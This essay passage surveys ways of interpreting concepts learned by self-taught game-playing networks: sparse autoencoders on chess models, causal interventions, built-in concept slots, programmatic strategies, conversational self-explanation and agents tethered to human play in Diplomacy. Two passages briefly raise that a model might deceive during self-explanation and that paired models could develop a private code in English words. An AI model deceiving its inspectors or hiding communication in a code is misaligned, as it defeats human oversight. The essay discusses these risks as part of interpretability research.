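To interpret a feature without a list of concepts, people look at the cases where it is most active. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to rate how consistent those cases were, from 1 to 5. Features from one of their methods, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, averaged 4.15, while the network's own units averaged 2.05. Some features remained unreadable, and language models could not label them reliably. Published examples may also be the most readable ones. *Chessformer* (2026) reduces this problem by showing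 the first 20 features from each layer of a chess model, in an arbitrary order. Most looked interpretable, but we would expect this because the model learned to predict human moves.

A harder problem is that a feature may be a product of the autoencoder rather than the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored only 3 to 8 per cent below fully trained ones on a test of how well five features together predict a known concept.

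Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. Those that don't recur often belong to a group that covers the same few dimensions in every run, even though the individual features differ. A feature that researchers can't read may therefore be an arbitrary part of a group that they can read as a whole.

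When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler methods match or beat sparse autoencoders at detecting it or steering a model towards it. Peng and colleagues accept this, but argue that the simpler methods can't list concepts nobody asked about. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance. Such a concept may still be familiar to people. For example, surprise might turn out to predict which headlines people click on. Finding such concepts therefore doesn't show that sparse autoencoders would reveal one that people lack.

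### Changing a feature to see what it does

Interventions can test a feature that has no name, because researchers can change the feature and record which moves become more likely. Interventions can also test a proposed description. In the position where Leela undervalued a checkmate, the queen can mate by taking a pawn on h7 because Black's rook does not defend that square. Lin and colleagues had found a feature that seemed to mark squares the opponent's rook defends. When they copied its activity from the neighbouring square, g7, to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent, as it should if the network now treated the pawn as defended.

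A small effect is harder to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in several places. Lin and colleagues blocked three features that carried the information that White's bishop controls h7, and the probability of mate fell only to 23.35 per cent. When they subtracted each feature's contribution twice, the probability fell to 0.7 per cent. But this goes beyond removing the features, so the second figure may overstate their effect.

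### Building concepts into the network

Engineers can also force a network to make its decisions through a layer of concepts. In the original design, the concept bottleneck, people choose and label the concepts, which reintroduces human data. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, let the network learn its own concepts. Their agents cooperate in games, including battles from StarCraft II. Each agent's network compresses what the agent has seen into a fixed number of slots, then calculates the value of each action from the slots. Each slot contains the probability that its concept is present and a blend of two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The network also has to reconstruct the agent's observations from the slots, so the slots must retain information about the game.

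The agents did as well as or better than those with conventional designs, and their advantage was clearest in the hardest battles. Performance dropped sharply on a complex map when they had only 8 slots, and using 24 brought little benefit on small maps.

Sun and colleagues still had to work out afterwards what the slots meant. They measured how much each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of one enemy, then matched each part to a different slot to maximize the total effect. This matched one slot to a particular enemy unit. The procedure labels a slot even if its content is a combination, such as "two enemies can reach the same ally". A slot also holds a list of numbers calculated from the agent's history, so it can contain information that its label leaves out.

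### Rewriting strategies as programs

People can read a program line by line, whatever produced it. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) express chess tactics as logical rules. A fork, for example, is a move after which the moved piece attacks opposing pieces on two different squares. Their algorithm searched for rules that fitted 1,297 moves from beginners' games, and the rules it found imitated beginners better than random play did. To use the method on a self-taught system, researchers would replace the beginners' moves with the system's own.

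They also trained a network to write short programs that steer an agent around a grid. On five of six tasks, its best program matched or beat the average score of an earlier method, after trying far fewer programs. On the sixth, it scored 0.66 against the earlier method's 0.80, but it tried 63 programs and the earlier method tried more than 30,000.

The method's weakness is its vocabulary, because Krishnan and colleagues chose the terms from which rules are built, such as "attacks". A concept that these terms don't cover would need a very long rule or have none. Minimo, the self-taught mathematics agent that couldn't make definitions, had a similar limitation. A program that agrees with a network on 95 per cent of moves may also miss exactly the 5 per cent that depend on an unfamiliar concept. Krishnan and colleagues have not yet tested whether players understand the rules or play better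 after reading them.

### Letting the system teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model explain itself in conversation, as a good teacher would. The model would track what the user knows, offer examples slightly beyond that, and adjust when the user is confused. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would introduce a concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", set puzzles about the concept and answer the player's questions.

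A conversation covers only what comes up in it, and the method needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues therefore consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might deceive. As one remedy, they suggest altering the model's internals during the conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the changes. The method is also difficult to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of it, so no two conversations are the same, and because nobody can easily check an explanation of something that no person knows.

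AlphaZero has no language, and a self-taught system is unlikely to learn a human one. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent that learned from scratch in a game with an open message channel would "almost certainly not converge to using English". An inspector can't ask such a system why it rejected a move, or tell it that an explanation was unclear.

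After the agent is trained, researchers could train a language model to translate the network's activity into English. This translator would need examples of activity paired with text, and if the text came from human commentators, it would learn to pick the nearest familiar phrase. For a ring of stones that a Go program misjudges, it would produce "this group is safe". A better translation would be "the program counts this group as safe, using a method that fails for rings", but no commentator would have written that about an ordinary game.

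A translator trained on enough chess might also work out the position from the network's activity and comment on that position. Its descriptions would then be sound chess commentary but would not describe the network's reasons. To check for this, researchers could alter one feature in the activity while keeping the position the same, and see whether the description changes to match.

Human commentary is not necessary, because a second model could try to rebuild the activity from the translator's text, and both could earn a reward when it succeeds. But as in the reconstruction game, the two models could develop a private code in English words, in which "a solid centre" meant something quite different from its usual sense.

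### Keeping agents close to human play

Another approach is to train a system to always stay close to what people do. The board game Diplomacy illustrates the possible drawbacks and benefits. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and must cooperate to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an agent called DORA learned by self-play with no human data. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, with an average score of 78 per cent after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where an equal share of the points is 14.3 per cent, DORA scored 11 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. SearchBot scored only 1.1 per cent against six copies of DORA. Two DORA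 agents from separate training runs also did badly against each other, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 per cent when outnumbered. DORA evidently played well among its own copies but had learned conventions that agents trained separately did not share.

The 2022 study by Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play close to a model that imitates human moves. Each player maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's strategy, τ is the imitation model, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the strength of the tether. Playing for certain a move that τ gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 costs λ × ln(10,000), or 9.2λ. With λ at 0.1, that is almost as much as a whole game is worth. With λ at 0.0001, it is less than a thousandth of a game. During training, the agent treats players as a mixture of types with different values of λ. When it plays, it mostly uses a very low value itself.

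The researchers entered two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game with one agent and six humans.

| Agent | Human data | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Tether throughout training | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Tether throughout training | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained to beat the imitation model | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

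Each score is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, so the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large for that. Human data therefore made the agent stronger when playing with people, although DORA had needed none to beat people in the two-player game. Starting from human games was not enough, because an agent that did so and then trained by ordinary self-play drifted away from human moves. It scored 15 per cent in a mixed field of programs, where Diplodocus scored 28 or 29. Agents trained with methods such as Other-Play, which aim for compatibility with people without using human data, have not yet played humans in a game this large.

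In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers on about 63 years of self-play, and trained some of them to also stay close to how people drove in just 30 minutes of human data. When tested in recorded human traffic, the agents trained with human data had fewer at-fault collisions (0.7 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without it) but drove off the road more often (1.4 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent). Both kinds of agent completed about 97 per cent of trips without any incident. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the agent, so this is only a rough test of how it would drive among people.

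These results concern behaviour, and an agent can make human-like moves for reasons no human has. Tethering an agent to human behaviour makes it easier to predict, but an inspector would still have to look inside it to learn its reasons. The tether also discourages moves that people would never think of, and finding those moves is much of the reason for training without human data.

### Design it in, or recover it afterwards?

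Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for interpreting networks after training instead of changing their design. In their view, built-in concepts scale poorly, often reduce performance and miss behaviour that emerges only when agents interact, while methods applied after training work on any existing system. They concede that these methods can produce convincing but false explanations, since there is no correct explanation to check them against. They also expect agents' invented codes to be hard to decode, and think researchers may only be able to find patterns and match similar messages.

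The argument for building concepts into a network is that self-play does not reward a network for keeping its concepts separate. By the end of training, a concept may be spread over so many units that two autoencoders divide it differently. Sun and colleagues' agents also show that built-in concepts need not reduce performance, at least in small battles with enough slots.

But their slots still needed interpreting afterwards. Unless people choose the concepts in advance, a system's design can determine where a concept will be but not what it will mean. This is useful in a new system because it gives inspectors far fewer places to search. They still need methods for recovering concepts, which are also the only option for a system that is already trained.

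### Four tests on one unknown feature

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on a self-taught chess network finds a feature, F, that matches no chess term. An inspector should first check that F reflects the network rather than one autoencoder's random start, by training several autoencoders from different starts and keeping F only if it recurs. The positions used should come from the network's own games. Lin and colleagues used human games, where a concept that people lack might rarely come up. The inspector should also choose F at random from the features that match no chess term, rather than pick whichever looks interesting.

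Causal use is the best place to start, because a feature that the network ignores is not worth anyone's time:

1. Causally used. Remove F in 1,000 positions where it is active, and add it in 1,000 similar positions where it is not, at strengths that occur in real play. Record which moves become more or less likely, and compare the effect with that of other features of similar strength. If nothing changes, look for duplicates in other layers and remove them together.
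2. Decodable. The encoder already computes F from this layer, so the useful question is where else a probe can find it. F's own activity supplies the labels, which means the inspector can train the probe without knowing what F is. If the probe does equally well on the raw board, F is little more than a copy of the input. If it also works on a second network trained from a different random start, F is not an accident of one run.
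3. Nameable. Some strong players study positions with and without F and write a description. Others use only the description to sort 200 new positions, half of them with F. Say they get 118 right. Guessing would give about 100, plus or minus 7, so the description captures something about F but misses most of it.
4. Teachable. New players study labelled examples without a description, then sort 100 new positions. Someone who guesses has about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting 65 or more right. A control group studies the same examples with shuffled labels, to allow for the benefit of practice. Say the learners average 74 and the control group 51.

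With these results, F is causally used and teachable but has no name. The players can give it one, and F then meets the standard for a readable concept. Other results would lead to other conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Removing F and its duplicates changes nothing | F is probably a by-product, and the inspector can set it aside |
| F affects moves, and a description predicts it well | F is readable, and people already had the concept |
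| F affects moves, and a second network learns it from the examples but players do not | F is a candidate for an alien concept |
| F affects moves, but neither players nor a second network can learn it | F is probably a fragment or a mixture, so test it together with related features |

The new positions in the last two tests should include strange ones, as the Go programs' trouble with rings shows. Players who fail should get more time and a chance to test their ideas against the network before anyone calls F alien.

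Even then, the inspector would know when F is active and which moves it favours. The inspector could use this to set an alarm that goes off when F is active, but could not predict what the network will do with F in a kind of position that nobody has tested.
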